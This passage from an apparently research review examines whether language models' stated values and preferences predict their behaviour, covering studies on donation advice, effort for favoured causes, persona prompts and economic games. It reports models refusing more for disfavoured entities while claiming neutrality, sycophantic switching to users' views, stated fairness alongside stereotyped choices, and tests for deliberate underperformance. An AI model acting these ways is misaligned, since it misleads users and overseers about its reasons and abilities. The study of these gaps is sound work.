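The objection applies fully to ValueActionLens, whose actions are first-person sentences similar to the portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire. It applies almost as strongly to Xu and colleagues' deed questions and to AIRiskDilemmas. It also applies to most of Gu and colleagues' situations, though their task of filling in a pronoun is closer to ordinary writing. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) also measured the altruistic behaviour of 24 models with a forced choice between two options. *Knowing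 But Not Doing*, which tests models on actions generated for problems from Reddit, belongs to a related debate about whether models know how to apply a value.

Models can choose from a list of options as part of a practical task, not only in a questionnaire. For example, if a user asks where to live and a model picks five neighbourhoods, those picks are the help the user asked for. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) used this task and two others in which models write freely.

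| Questionnaire | Task | What raises the task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write 48 reference letters for women and men | More gender-stereotyped wording |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend 5 of 20 neighbourhoods to white and Black users | Better-off areas for white users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise on 227 dilemmas | Advice that favours care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity |

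Across 16 models, the correlations between questionnaire scores and scores on the matching tasks were weakly positive or negative, so the questionnaires were poor predictors of behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and kindness. The questionnaires did correlate with one another much as they do in people, at .47 for sexism and racism, but this is little evidence that any of them predicts what a model writes.

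This is the best evidence here that the gap extends beyond multiple-choice answers, but several weaknesses make it hard to say how large the gap is. The sexism measure's list of "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so ordinary grammar raises the count in letters about women. The models also differed little on some tasks. Their sexism scores ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, which makes the models hard to rank reliably. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about .5 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Some questionnaire answers were also unstable. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

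The negative correlation for racism may partly reflect differences in ability. The smallest Gemma model showed almost no difference between white and Black users, while the difference grew steadily with size among the Qwen 2.5 models. A very small model may not have learned which neighbourhoods are well off, and without that it can't favour anyone. Larger models may have learned this and also how to score low on a test of prejudice. That would produce a negative correlation across models even if a questionnaire could track changes within one model. The recommendations would still be a problem, because larger models that scored low for racism steered white users toward better-off areas, and a developer who relied on the questionnaire would have missed this.

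### Changing one side

Two of the studies tried to change the models' answers or choices as well as measure gaps. Xu and colleagues trained models to reverse their answers to either the word questions or the deed questions, then tested the other kind. The trained answers changed far more than the untrained ones, and a substantial share of the untrained answers moved in the wrong direction. Broader training improved consistency, and adding new situations helped much more than rewording the same questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached a consistency of .71 when the training simply repeated each question, .74 when it used paraphrases and .86 when it added newly written situations with matching answers.

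Mahajan and colleagues instead prompted each model with its own stated ranking of the 16 values and told it to let the higher-ranked value win any conflict. The match between the stated ranking and the ranking calculated from the model's choices improved modestly for a few models and worsened for many, including all the Claude models. But a model that followed the instruction perfectly could also score badly on this measure. Under the instruction, the model compares only the highest-ranked value on each side, while the scoring gives a win to every value behind the chosen action. A value ranked fifteenth would win whenever it supported the same action as the value ranked first. Counting how often each choice followed the instruction would test more directly whether the prompt worked.

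## Do a model's stated preferences shape its advice and its work?

Other studies start from concrete outcomes instead of broad values. They test whether a model that says it would rather save 60 elephants than 60 cockroaches also recommends the elephant charity, or writes a better essay when elephants stand to benefit. So far, researchers have found that models' advice follows such preferences closely, but the quality of their work barely changes.

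### From pairs to a ranking

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) sets out a widely used way of measuring these preferences. The researchers describe two outcomes to the model, ask which it would prefer, and tell it to reply only "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can influence the answer, they also ask with the order swapped, then combine the results into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

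To turn these probabilities into a ranking, they fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the language model favours it. The utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability that outcome *x* beats outcome *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ uses the normal curve to convert the difference into a probability. Two outcomes with the same mean each win half the time.

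Suppose a model chooses between saving 60 people, 60 elephants and 60 cockroaches, two at a time. It picks the people over the elephants 90 times out of 100 when the people come first and 78 when they come second, or 84% overall. It also picks the elephants over the cockroaches 84% of the time. If every outcome has a variance of one half, the bottom of the fraction is 1, and a preference of 84% corresponds to a difference in utility of about 1. We can give the people a utility of 1, the elephants 0 and the cockroaches −1, though 11, 10 and 9 would work equally well because only the differences matter. The difference of 2 between people and cockroaches predicts that the model will pick the people about 98% of the time. If it does, a single scale describes all three choices. If it usually picks the cockroaches over the people, its preferences are circular and no ranking fits them.

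Mazeika and colleagues collected such choices from 23 models, using 500 outcomes. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. They conclude that these models have value systems that guide their actions. But they mostly measured stated preferences, as they acknowledge, so a consistent ranking shows only that a model answers this kind of question consistently.

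### Advice to a lottery winner

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested what else such a ranking predicts. Their study, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, covers five leading models and 72 entities of one type that a person might donate to. They withhold the models' and entities' names.

The researchers asked each model about every pair of entities five times and calculated Elo ratings from the answers. They also had the models rank 36 of the entities directly, and the two rankings correlated between .91 and .92. As a check, they had the models sort the same 36 entities alphabetically. The models' alphabetical lists were almost perfect and had almost no relation to the preference order, so the preferences weren't a by-product of how models sort lists.

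In separate queries, a simulated user who has won $1,000 in a lottery asks which of two entities to give it to, and another user wants to divide $100,000 among 36 entities. Neither prompt includes an instruction for the model to act on its own preferences. As a measure of refusal, Slama and colleagues also recorded how often they had to repeat the $1,000 question before the model gave a usable answer. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's preferences and its behaviour. The last column comes from a reading test in which the user promises to donate a prize to an entity.

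| Model | Advice on $1,000 | Division of $100,000 | Fewer refusals | Reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .94 | .91 | .57 | .15 (not significant) |
| B | .96 | .80 | .76 | .55 |
| C | .98 | .90 | .83 | .64 |
| D | .98 | .90 | .66 | −.24 |
| E | .98 | .90 | .81 | −.10 (not significant) |

All five models recommended the entities they preferred, and refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low. Refusals were disproportionately common when both entities ranked low. The reasons the models gave didn't always reveal this pattern. Model B cited neutrality in 92% of its refusals, yet its refusals depended on which entities the user named.

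The link between preferences and refusals is weaker than the correlations suggest, because the correlations compare averages for whole entities. Across individual queries, the preferences account for only 5% to 31% of the variation in attempts. Low-ranked entities may also be more controversial, and controversy could cause both their low rankings and the refusals.

### Is the advice just the same question again?

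A correlation of .98 is very high by the standards of the previous two sections, and the wording of the questions may explain much of it. The "preference" question asks which entity "has the most positive impact on the world". A sensible adviser would consider much the same thing when a lottery winner asks where to donate. The user with $100,000 even says that more money should go to "more useful" entities. On this reading, the model is making the same judgment in both cases, about which entity does more good.

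The figures support this reading. The models' pairwise preferences correlated more strongly with their pairwise donation advice than with their direct rankings of the same kind of entity, even though the rankings were another way of asking about impact. The comparison isn't exact, since the direct ranking covered half as many entities and used a different format. The compatibility principle predicts a strong correlation between the preferences and the advice.

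The ranking also may not measure a preference in the ordinary sense. Someone can believe that a malaria charity does the most good and still care more about the local theatre. If the ranking reflected the models' beliefs about impact, recommending the entity they rated highest was honest advice.

The result is still useful. The model's advice to a user about their own money matched its ranking, whether we call that ranking a preference or a belief. The pairwise questions are therefore a good test for a developer who wants to know which causes an assistant will recommend. The refusals are harder to explain as restatement, because nobody asked the models which entities they would rather not discuss.

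### Working for a favoured cause

Slama and colleagues' other tests attach an entity to an unrelated task. In the reading test, the model answers a true-or-false question about a passage, and the user says that a correct answer will win $1,000 for the entity. The 9,427 questions come from BoolQ, a standard reading test.

Models B and C were more accurate when a preferred entity stood to benefit, and Model D was less accurate. Model C's accuracy rose only slightly, from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers. Its correlation can still be as high as .64 because each entity's score averages thousands of questions, so even tiny differences can rank the entities reliably. The same pattern appeared on another 3,270 questions, which suggests that the effect is real, though too small for any user to notice.

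The models also attempted longer tasks using tools, including web search and a command line. These were 53 tasks from GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and 16 hacking puzzles from Cybench. Slama and colleagues compared each model's success for its five most preferred entities with its success for its five least preferred, and found no significant difference for any model. However, this test could only have detected a fairly large effect, and would have missed one the size of Model C's in the reading test. With 1,325 GAIA runs per model for each group of entities, the margin of error on the difference could be as wide as four percentage points. For Cybench, it could be seven.

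Slama and colleagues have since published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In a revised abstract on the institute's website, they report the same findings and add that the study doesn't directly measure sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

### Why a null result needed an effort instruction

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) includes a positive control, because an unchanged score means little without one.

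The researchers first considered standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. An accompanying post, *Do LLMs Have Desires*, reports that even a strongly worded instruction to try harder did not raise scores on three of these tests. Models seem to do their best on these problems by default, so a promised reward could hardly have improved the results. The same may be true of the GAIA and Cybench tasks.

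Zhou and Ackerman therefore used four kinds of writing in which telling a model to try harder did improve the result: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. They measured seven models' preferences over outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the rankings were consistent.

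Each model then did the same writing task twice, as an entry in a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. For example, one prize might be saving 1,000 people of one religion and the other saving a single person of another. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the prizes, and the majority decided. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs. The table gives the results for the rest, along with three comparisons that used the same procedure.

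| First prompt | Second prompt | First text wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred prizes made no detectable difference overall, or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The effort instruction improved the writing in 25 of the 28. The two prompts used to test the instruction offered the same prize, a healthcare project at a children's hospital, so only the instruction could explain the difference.

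The effort instruction was the positive control. Without it, 51.2% might have meant that the models were already writing as well as they could, or that the judges couldn't recognise better writing. The 76.8% shows that the models could improve and that the judges noticed. Incident reports also grew by about 66 words under the effort instruction, but by fewer than two when the prize was one the model preferred. The confidence interval puts any average benefit from preferred prizes at less than four points above chance, compared with 27 for the instruction.

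The description of the prize can influence the text, so the models don't always ignore it. When the prize was something harmful, like research on weapons against an ethnic group, the writing got worse, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals.

That comparison also shows a limit of the main result. In three of the four areas, even the lowest-ranked prize does some good, such as saving one cockroach, so the experiment mostly compares a large benefit with a small one, and rarely a benefit with something the model rejects. Policies are the exception, since the low-ranked ones include a national abortion ban and a wider death penalty. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest utility differences, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. In their post, Zhou and Ackerman attribute this advantage to the policy pairs, where the models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked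 low and no better for those they ranked high. The trend across all pairs was not significant. The experiment is good evidence that these models don't write better for a prize they favour, but weaker evidence that they never write worse for one they reject.

A commenter on the post suggested that the models could tell that the prizes were fake. Zhou and Ackerman reply that harmful prizes in the same prompts changed the writing, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first point is less persuasive, because training against harmful requests could make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions weapons, whether or not it treats the sponsor as real. Zhou and Ackerman also turned reasoning on for the essay task, and the preferred prizes still had no effect.

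### Choosing the work

A preference can affect how well a model does a task, and it might also affect which task the model chooses. Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from what someone chooses instead of what they say. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) looked for such preferences by having 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had chosen.

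In the first of three experiments, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures, or writing 20 or 40 crossword clues. They chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when both kinds of task involved the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but Wang and colleagues also asked models to write whatever they liked, then created questions that would produce similar writing. These "leisure" questions tend to invite abstract reflection, and nearly every model preferred them to anything that people had asked. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

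In the third experiment, the options were professional tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments. Technical and scientific work ranked highest, and property, retail and finance ranked lowest. The models' preferences were less alike for these tasks than for the questions.

These preferences could matter when an assistant decides which jobs in a queue to do first, but they matter less when a user asks a single question and the model has no alternative to choose. The experiments also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens (a few hundred words at most), so they learned which job a model started but not whether it finished. Several models strongly favoured the option in one position in the prompt, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically. Language models labelled the questions, and the models being tested may prefer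 or avoid some other feature that goes along with a label.

Wang and colleagues did not ask the models to rate the tasks separately, so their experiments can't show whether statements predict choices. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In independent sessions, the models chose between two tasks and carried out the one they chose. When a model made the same choice both times, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other. Ratings given before a task also correlated at .33 with the quality of the work, as judged by a language model.

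The last figure compares different tasks, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result. A model may rate explaining code above counting to a billion and also be better at explaining code. Zhou and Ackerman make a similar point in their post, suggesting that such a rating may partly be a prediction of how well the model will do. Their experiment avoids this problem because the writing task stays the same and only the prize changes.

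These studies suggest that a stated preference predicts behaviour when the task calls for much the same judgment. A model that ranks an entity highly recommends it, and a model that rates a task highly chooses it. When the task is fixed and the preference concerns only what happens afterwards, the preference predicts almost nothing about the model's behaviour. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful pushes them strongly to do well whoever benefits. They also raise the possibility that the preferences are only associations learned from text, strong enough to settle a comparison but too weak to affect effort. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

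A model's answers to preference questions may not carry over to another task, even one that consists of choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from one-off decisions with those inferred from strategic games. Models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the one-off decisions than in the games.

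### Preferences that nobody assigned

Most of these experiments measured preferences that the models already had, so they concern the value–action gap and not transfer. Slama and colleagues note that their correlations don't establish causation, and propose steering the models to test for it. Ordinary training on the same texts could have produced both a model's ranking and its advice.

Nahum and colleagues came closest to testing this, by adding a sentence to the start of a task. The promise of a $1,000 reward raised the models' motivation ratings and made them more likely to choose the task. But encouraging sentences like this did not reliably improve the work. Sentences describing the task as pointless lowered both the ratings and the quality of the work, but one of them also included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less.

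Mazeika and colleagues also changed one model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly. They report that the change reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. Asking that model the lottery winner's question before and after the change would show whether its advice also changed.

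## Does an assigned persona change behaviour or only self-description?

A persona prompt is the easiest kind of steering to write, and the model's answers to a questionnaire given right afterwards often suggest that it worked. Two linked studies, by largely the same researchers, tested whether the model's behaviour changed as well. They assigned personality traits and characters instead of values, but the same question applies to both.

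### Agreeable and disciplined characters

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models a persona that was either agreeable or disciplined. They phrased it in three ways taken from earlier research. They either began with "You are a character who is", asked the model to respond in a way that matched a description, or told it to adopt an identity and stay strictly within it. Each phrasing came with three sets of adjectives, such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate".

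The models then filled in two questionnaires. One, the Big Five Inventory, covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low moods). The other covers self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals.

Han and colleagues paired each persona with one task. Agreeable people tend to go along with others, so the researchers tested the agreeable persona for sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinion. The model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user who gave the opposite answer and called it more ethical. The researchers recorded whether the model switched. People with strong self-regulation tend to take fewer risks, so the researchers tested the disciplined persona for risk-taking with a card game. The model decided how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards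 added points, while a bad card subtracted points and ended the game.

To compare the effects, Han and colleagues tested how well each score reveals whether a run used the persona. Leaving out the control variables, the calculation is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *βz*

Here *p* is the probability that the run used the persona, *b* is a constant and *z* is the score in standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation multiplies the odds by *e*^β. For self-rated agreeableness, β was between about 3.6 and 4.4 across the three phrasings, so one standard deviation multiplied the odds by roughly 37 or more. For sycophancy, β was between −0.05 and 0.32, which multiplies the odds by 0.95 to 1.4. The contrast was the same for the disciplined persona, where β was 2.2 to 2.9 for self-rated self-regulation and −0.14 to 0.20 for the number of cards.

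These coefficients show how easy the persona is to detect, not how much the behaviour changed. The sycophancy result was statistically significant for at least one phrasing, so the agreeable persona may have had a small effect. The two sets of figures also aren't strictly comparable, because the questionnaire calculation used all six trait scores together and the behavioural one used a single score, but the contrast is probably too large for this to explain.

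A persona may also show up most clearly in questionnaire answers about a trait other than the one its author intended. The disciplined persona was easier to detect from self-rated conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than from self-regulation.

A bigger concern is that the tasks left a persona little room to have an effect. An agreeable person can disagree kindly, but the model could reply only "yes" or "no". The model's instructions in the card game were to maximise its points, and a disciplined, goal-oriented player would do that whether it meant taking many cards or few. Suppose that 29 cards earn 10 points each and three are bad. To get the highest expected score, a player should turn over 19 cards if a bad one loses 35 points and 10 if it loses 65, regardless of how much self-control the player has.

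Han and colleagues also had no positive control, such as a direct instruction to side with the user, so their tasks may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change in behaviour.

Without the personas, the same models' trait scores predicted five kinds of behaviour poorly. About 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, which is more than chance alone would usually produce, so the scores probably carried some information. But only 52% of those significant associations ran in the direction that psychologists have found in people, so interpreting the scores like a person's would have given the wrong direction about half the time.

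### Asking about the behaviour itself

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, so the problem might have been the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this in their follow-up with 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept the sycophancy task, the card game and two other tasks from the earlier study. In the honesty task, the model answers a factual question and rates its confidence in the answer, then rates it again later. In the implicit bias task, it assigns each of a set of words with good or bad associations to one of two social groups.

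Alongside the Big Five, the researchers used questionnaires based on the theory of planned behaviour, which ask about a specific act. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while a questionnaire of this kind asks whether it intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. Each task had two versions of this questionnaire, each describing a different policy, such as avoiding losses or pursuing gains. The researchers never told the models to follow the policy or to act consistently with their answers.

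They then ran each model under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and neutral system prompt. With two policies, this gave 54 pairs of ratings and behaviour for each model and task. They scored behaviour by how well it fitted the policy in the questionnaire, and correlated that score with the ratings. The questionnaire and the task shared a conversation in some runs and were in separate conversations in others. The table gives the correlations, averaged over the models.

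| Task | Questionnaire measure | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 | No significant change |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

Within one conversation, the specific questionnaires correlated with behaviour at .40 on average in the honesty, sycophancy and card tasks, which involve the deliberate choices the theory covers. This is close to the human figures for intentions, although the average also includes attitudes and other measures. The best Big Five correlations on the same tasks were .06 to .07, too small to distinguish from zero.

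The compatibility principle predicts this. The comparison does favour the specific questionnaire, because it names the policy the researchers then use to score the behaviour. They acknowledge this and say the closer match is what they wanted to test.

In separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy and mostly survived for honesty. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation when the researchers combined the tasks. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. The average correlation for honesty was .53, but few models were close to it. Three had correlations of .86 or higher, and seven had .15 or lower.

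### Common cause and priming

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two ways a model's questionnaire answers could match its behaviour. One is a common cause, where something in the model shapes both, as caution may shape both how a person talks in an interview and how they play cards. The other is priming, where the questionnaire is still in the conversation when the model does the task and influences what it generates. Of the two, only a common cause can operate across separate conversations.

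The researchers therefore compared behaviour with and without a questionnaire in view.

| Earlier in the conversation | Switches to the user's view | Cards turned over, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about judging independently, or about avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about deferring when uncertain, or about pursuing gains | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five questions | 17% | 13.2 |
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |

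The sycophancy results are strong evidence of priming. The models gave way to the user in 55% of cases without a questionnaire, but almost never after questions about independent judgment. Even a general personality questionnaire reduced the rate to 17%. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost completely reversed their behaviour without the questionnaire.

Their stated intentions were much steadier than their behaviour. Ratings on the sycophancy questionnaire correlated .59 across the two kinds of session, while behaviour correlated −.02. A developer who asks a model about sycophancy and then tests it in the same conversation could badly underestimate how often it gives way to users.

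These figures also provide part of the control that *The Personality Illusion* lacked. Average behaviour in both the sycophancy task and the card game changed a great deal with the preceding text, so both tasks are sensitive to wording. This makes it less likely that insensitive tasks explain the weak persona effects, although the two studies share only some of their models. A questionnaire that described the behaviour being measured seems to have influenced the models more than a few adjectives about character did.

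The questions may prime the model even without its own answers, because they also stay in its context and describe the policy in some detail. To separate the effect of the questions from that of the answers, the researchers could have shown a model the questions with someone else's answers, or with none.

The honesty result is better evidence for a common cause, because much of the correlation remained when the model could not see the questionnaire. But the paired sessions still had the same temperature, random seed and system prompt. Any of these might have influenced both the ratings and the behaviour, so the common cause need not be a lasting disposition from training.

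### What a correlation within one model can hide

Each of these correlations combines runs from two policies, which can make the link between answers and behaviour look closer than it is. Suppose a model rates independent judgment at about 6, and its behaviour nearly always fits that policy. It rates deferring at about 3, and its behaviour fits that policy about 40% of the time. The correlation over 54 runs could be close to 1 almost entirely because of the difference between the two policies, even if higher ratings never went with better-fitting behaviour among runs that used the same questionnaire.

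Kocielnik and colleagues found this pattern in the honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias tasks, where the plotted runs formed two separate clusters, one for each policy. Only the card game showed a gradual relation within each policy.

They also paired runs with the same settings but different policies, and tested whether a larger difference in ratings went with a larger difference in behaviour. The correlation rose from .22 to .46 for the card game and fell from .47 to −.02 for sycophancy. By this test, the card game's link is the most convincing, although it is the weakest of the three positive ones in the table. The test doesn't work for honesty because its two policies, well-calibrated confidence and stable confidence, are not opposites.

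The correlation for implicit bias is negative because the models' behaviour fitted the "intuitive" policy well and the policy they endorsed badly. They tended to endorse sorting words without bias, but their sorting followed stereotypes whichever questionnaire they had seen.

Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with a pattern in people, where greater effort to suppress a prejudice is associated with more biased results on such tests. They suggest that safety training has taught the models to endorse fairness but left older word associations in place. They don't claim that stating a fair intention makes a model more biased. The bias scores correlated .98 between the two kinds of session, which fits the safety-training explanation. If that explanation is right, an auditor who relied on the models' stated intentions would miss the bias.

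### Steadier answers, unchanged agreement

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a fixed identity would bring answers and behaviour closer together by replacing the 27 combinations of settings with 30 characters from PersonaHub, a large collection of character descriptions. They chose characters with different backgrounds, jobs and personalities.

The personas made the models' ratings more consistent between sessions in 75% of the combinations of model and task. The change was largest for self-rated openness in the Big Five, where the correlation between sessions with the same settings rose from .01 without personas to .61 with them.

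Agreement between answers and behaviour did not improve in the same way. The nine models that had no positive link between the two across sessions still had none. For sycophancy the correlation rose only from −.07 to .09, and for honesty it fell from .53 to .38. The fall in honesty came mainly from the three models with the highest correlations, which dropped to between .64 and .79. There was no significant change under a second statistical method that is less sensitive to those three models.

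Kocielnik and colleagues warn that products built on personas may differ in how they describe themselves but not in how they behave. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they did not choose the characters to make a model more cautious or more deferential, and a character's occupation gives little indication of how many cards to turn over. The personas also increased the variety of answers on the specific questionnaires only modestly, and not to a statistically significant degree.

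The result therefore shows that a persona doesn't close the value–action gap by itself. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because the researchers were not trying to move behaviour in a particular direction. Han and colleagues did try, so their experiment tests transfer more directly, although its tasks are narrow.

### When prompts do change conduct

People can notice a persona in conversation even if it has little effect on a yes-or-no answer. Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which people could often recognise the character a model was meant to play. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave personalities to 500 chatbots based on GPT-4o, then had 500 people each talk to one and rate it. According to Kocielnik and colleagues' summary, the chatbots' own answers to personality questionnaires diverged from the personalities users perceived.

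If a personality prompt is in place during both the questionnaire and the conversation, the prompt could make the model's self-description and behaviour match closely even if the model has no lasting disposition.

People notice personas, but this doesn't contradict the weak effects that Han and colleagues measured. Users can judge a chatbot's warmth, tone and choice of words, which disappear when a model must reply with "yes", "no" or a number. A persona may therefore change how a model talks without changing what it decides. However, *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), a study of an economic game, describes earlier work in which a model's mathematical accuracy varied with its persona.

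*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate et al., 2025) provides better evidence that a prompt can change decisions. Its method, ConflictScope, uses a language model to write scenarios in which two values from a given list conflict. The model under test answers a multiple-choice question about the scenario. In a more open test, it replies to a message that a user in that situation might send, and the researchers assess which value the reply supports.

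In the open conversations, models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal values such as the user's autonomy, than in their answers to questions about the same conflicts. Even those answers were therefore an imperfect guide to the help a user would receive.

Liu and colleagues then put a detailed ranking of the values in the system prompt. This improved the models' agreement with that ranking by 14%, which they describe as moderate success. The result is the main counterexample to the idea that prompts change only what models say about themselves, because the models were responding to users' requests for help rather than describing themselves.

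The prompt was also more like a direct instruction than a persona. An order of priority settles which value should win when two conflict, whereas the word "agreeable" leaves open whether a compassionate character should change a moral verdict to please someone. Under the compatibility principle, we would expect the more specific prompt to have a larger effect.

But specific instructions don't always work. When Mahajan and colleagues told models to follow a ranking of values, the models' choices often matched the ranking less closely, though the scoring may partly explain this. ConflictScope avoids the scoring problem by setting only two values against each other. To compare personas with rankings directly, researchers could give the same model a trait persona in some runs and a ranking of values in others, then test both on the same conversations.

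## Do assigned values change how models divide money?

Dividing money can show a persona's effect more fully than the tasks in the previous section did. A model with $100 can keep it all, give away half or give away everything, so researchers can measure the effect of steering in dollars. Economists have also given people such tasks for decades, so there are human results for comparison.

### Three games

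In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another. The recipient can't reward a generous split or punish a stingy one, so a dictator who cares only about their own payoff gives nothing. Economists therefore treat giving in this game as evidence of generosity or a concern for fairness. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people gave away about 28% of the money on average.

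In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the proposer's offer, and then neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones. Because rejection costs them money, it is good evidence that they object to the unfairness. A high offer is harder to interpret, since a selfish proposer who fears rejection will make one too.

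In a public goods game, the members of a group decide whether to pay into a common pool, which grows and is then shared equally. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used three players, who could each keep or contribute 10 points per round. A player's payoff was

payoff = *r* × (total contributions) / 3 − own contribution

When *r* is 2, a contribution of 10 returns 6.67 to every player, including the contributor. The contributor loses 3.33, while the group as a whole gains 10. If all three contribute, each gains 10, but a player who keeps their points while the other two contribute gains 13.33. Contributing shows a willingness to give something up for the group, although over several rounds a selfish player may also contribute, hoping others will follow.

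### Putting a number on fairness

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for how much people dislike unequal outcomes. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the player's utility is

*U* = *x* − *α* max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *α* is the weight on being behind and *β* the weight on being ahead. A purely selfish player has zero for both.

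Suppose a dictator gives away *g* of $100, up to half. The dictator keeps 100 − *g* and is ahead by 100 − 2*g*, so

*U* = 100 − *g* − *β*(100 − 2*g*) = 100(1 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1)*g*

Each extra dollar the dictator gives changes their utility by 2*β* − 1, which is positive only if *β* is greater than 0.5. The dictator therefore gives half if *β* is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game gets an offer of *s*, less than half. Accepting is worth *s* − *α*(100 − 2*s*) and rejecting is worth zero, so the responder accepts only if *s* is at least 100*α* / (1 + 2*α*). With an *α* of 1, that minimum is about $33.

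Researchers can also infer these weights from a model's choices. According to *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, GPT-4o's play in a series of games implied a weight of 0.67 on being ahead, compared with 0.24 for people, and a weight of 0.18 on being behind, close to the human 0.16. By the formulas above, a player with GPT-4o's weights would give half as a dictator and reject offers below about $13. These figures are approximate because the paper's own formula also included a moral term. A person with the average human weights would give nothing as a dictator. People give 28% on average partly because their weights vary, and some have a *β* well above the average.

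Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, estimated the same weights for nine openly available models playing dictator. The weight on being ahead, converted from the logarithms they report, was between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.42 for people. A tenth model, Gemma 3, always gave nothing, so they could not estimate its weights.

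Most of these models therefore favoured something near an even split before steering. Steering such a model toward fairness may change nothing, because its choices are already fair. Steering it toward selfishness is a better test because the split has more room to change.

### From orders to demographic labels

Persona prompts range from those that almost specify the split to those that barely relate to it. At the first extreme, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, told models "You only care about your own payoff", or used the same sentence with fairness or the players' total payoff instead. The 2023 draft of the study, an early attempt to use models as subjects in economic experiments, tested versions of GPT-3. The current version tests four later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As dictators, the models chose between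 two fixed allocations, such as 600 for themselves and 400 for the other player, or 300 for themselves and 700 for the other player.

The models followed these personas almost perfectly over 100 runs of each game. In one of the few exceptions, DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B failed to pick the more equal allocation when the persona cared only about fairness. But the prompt specifies the quantity to maximise and the game lists the numbers, so the result mainly shows that models can follow instructions. It is more useful as a positive control than as evidence that a model has adopted a value.

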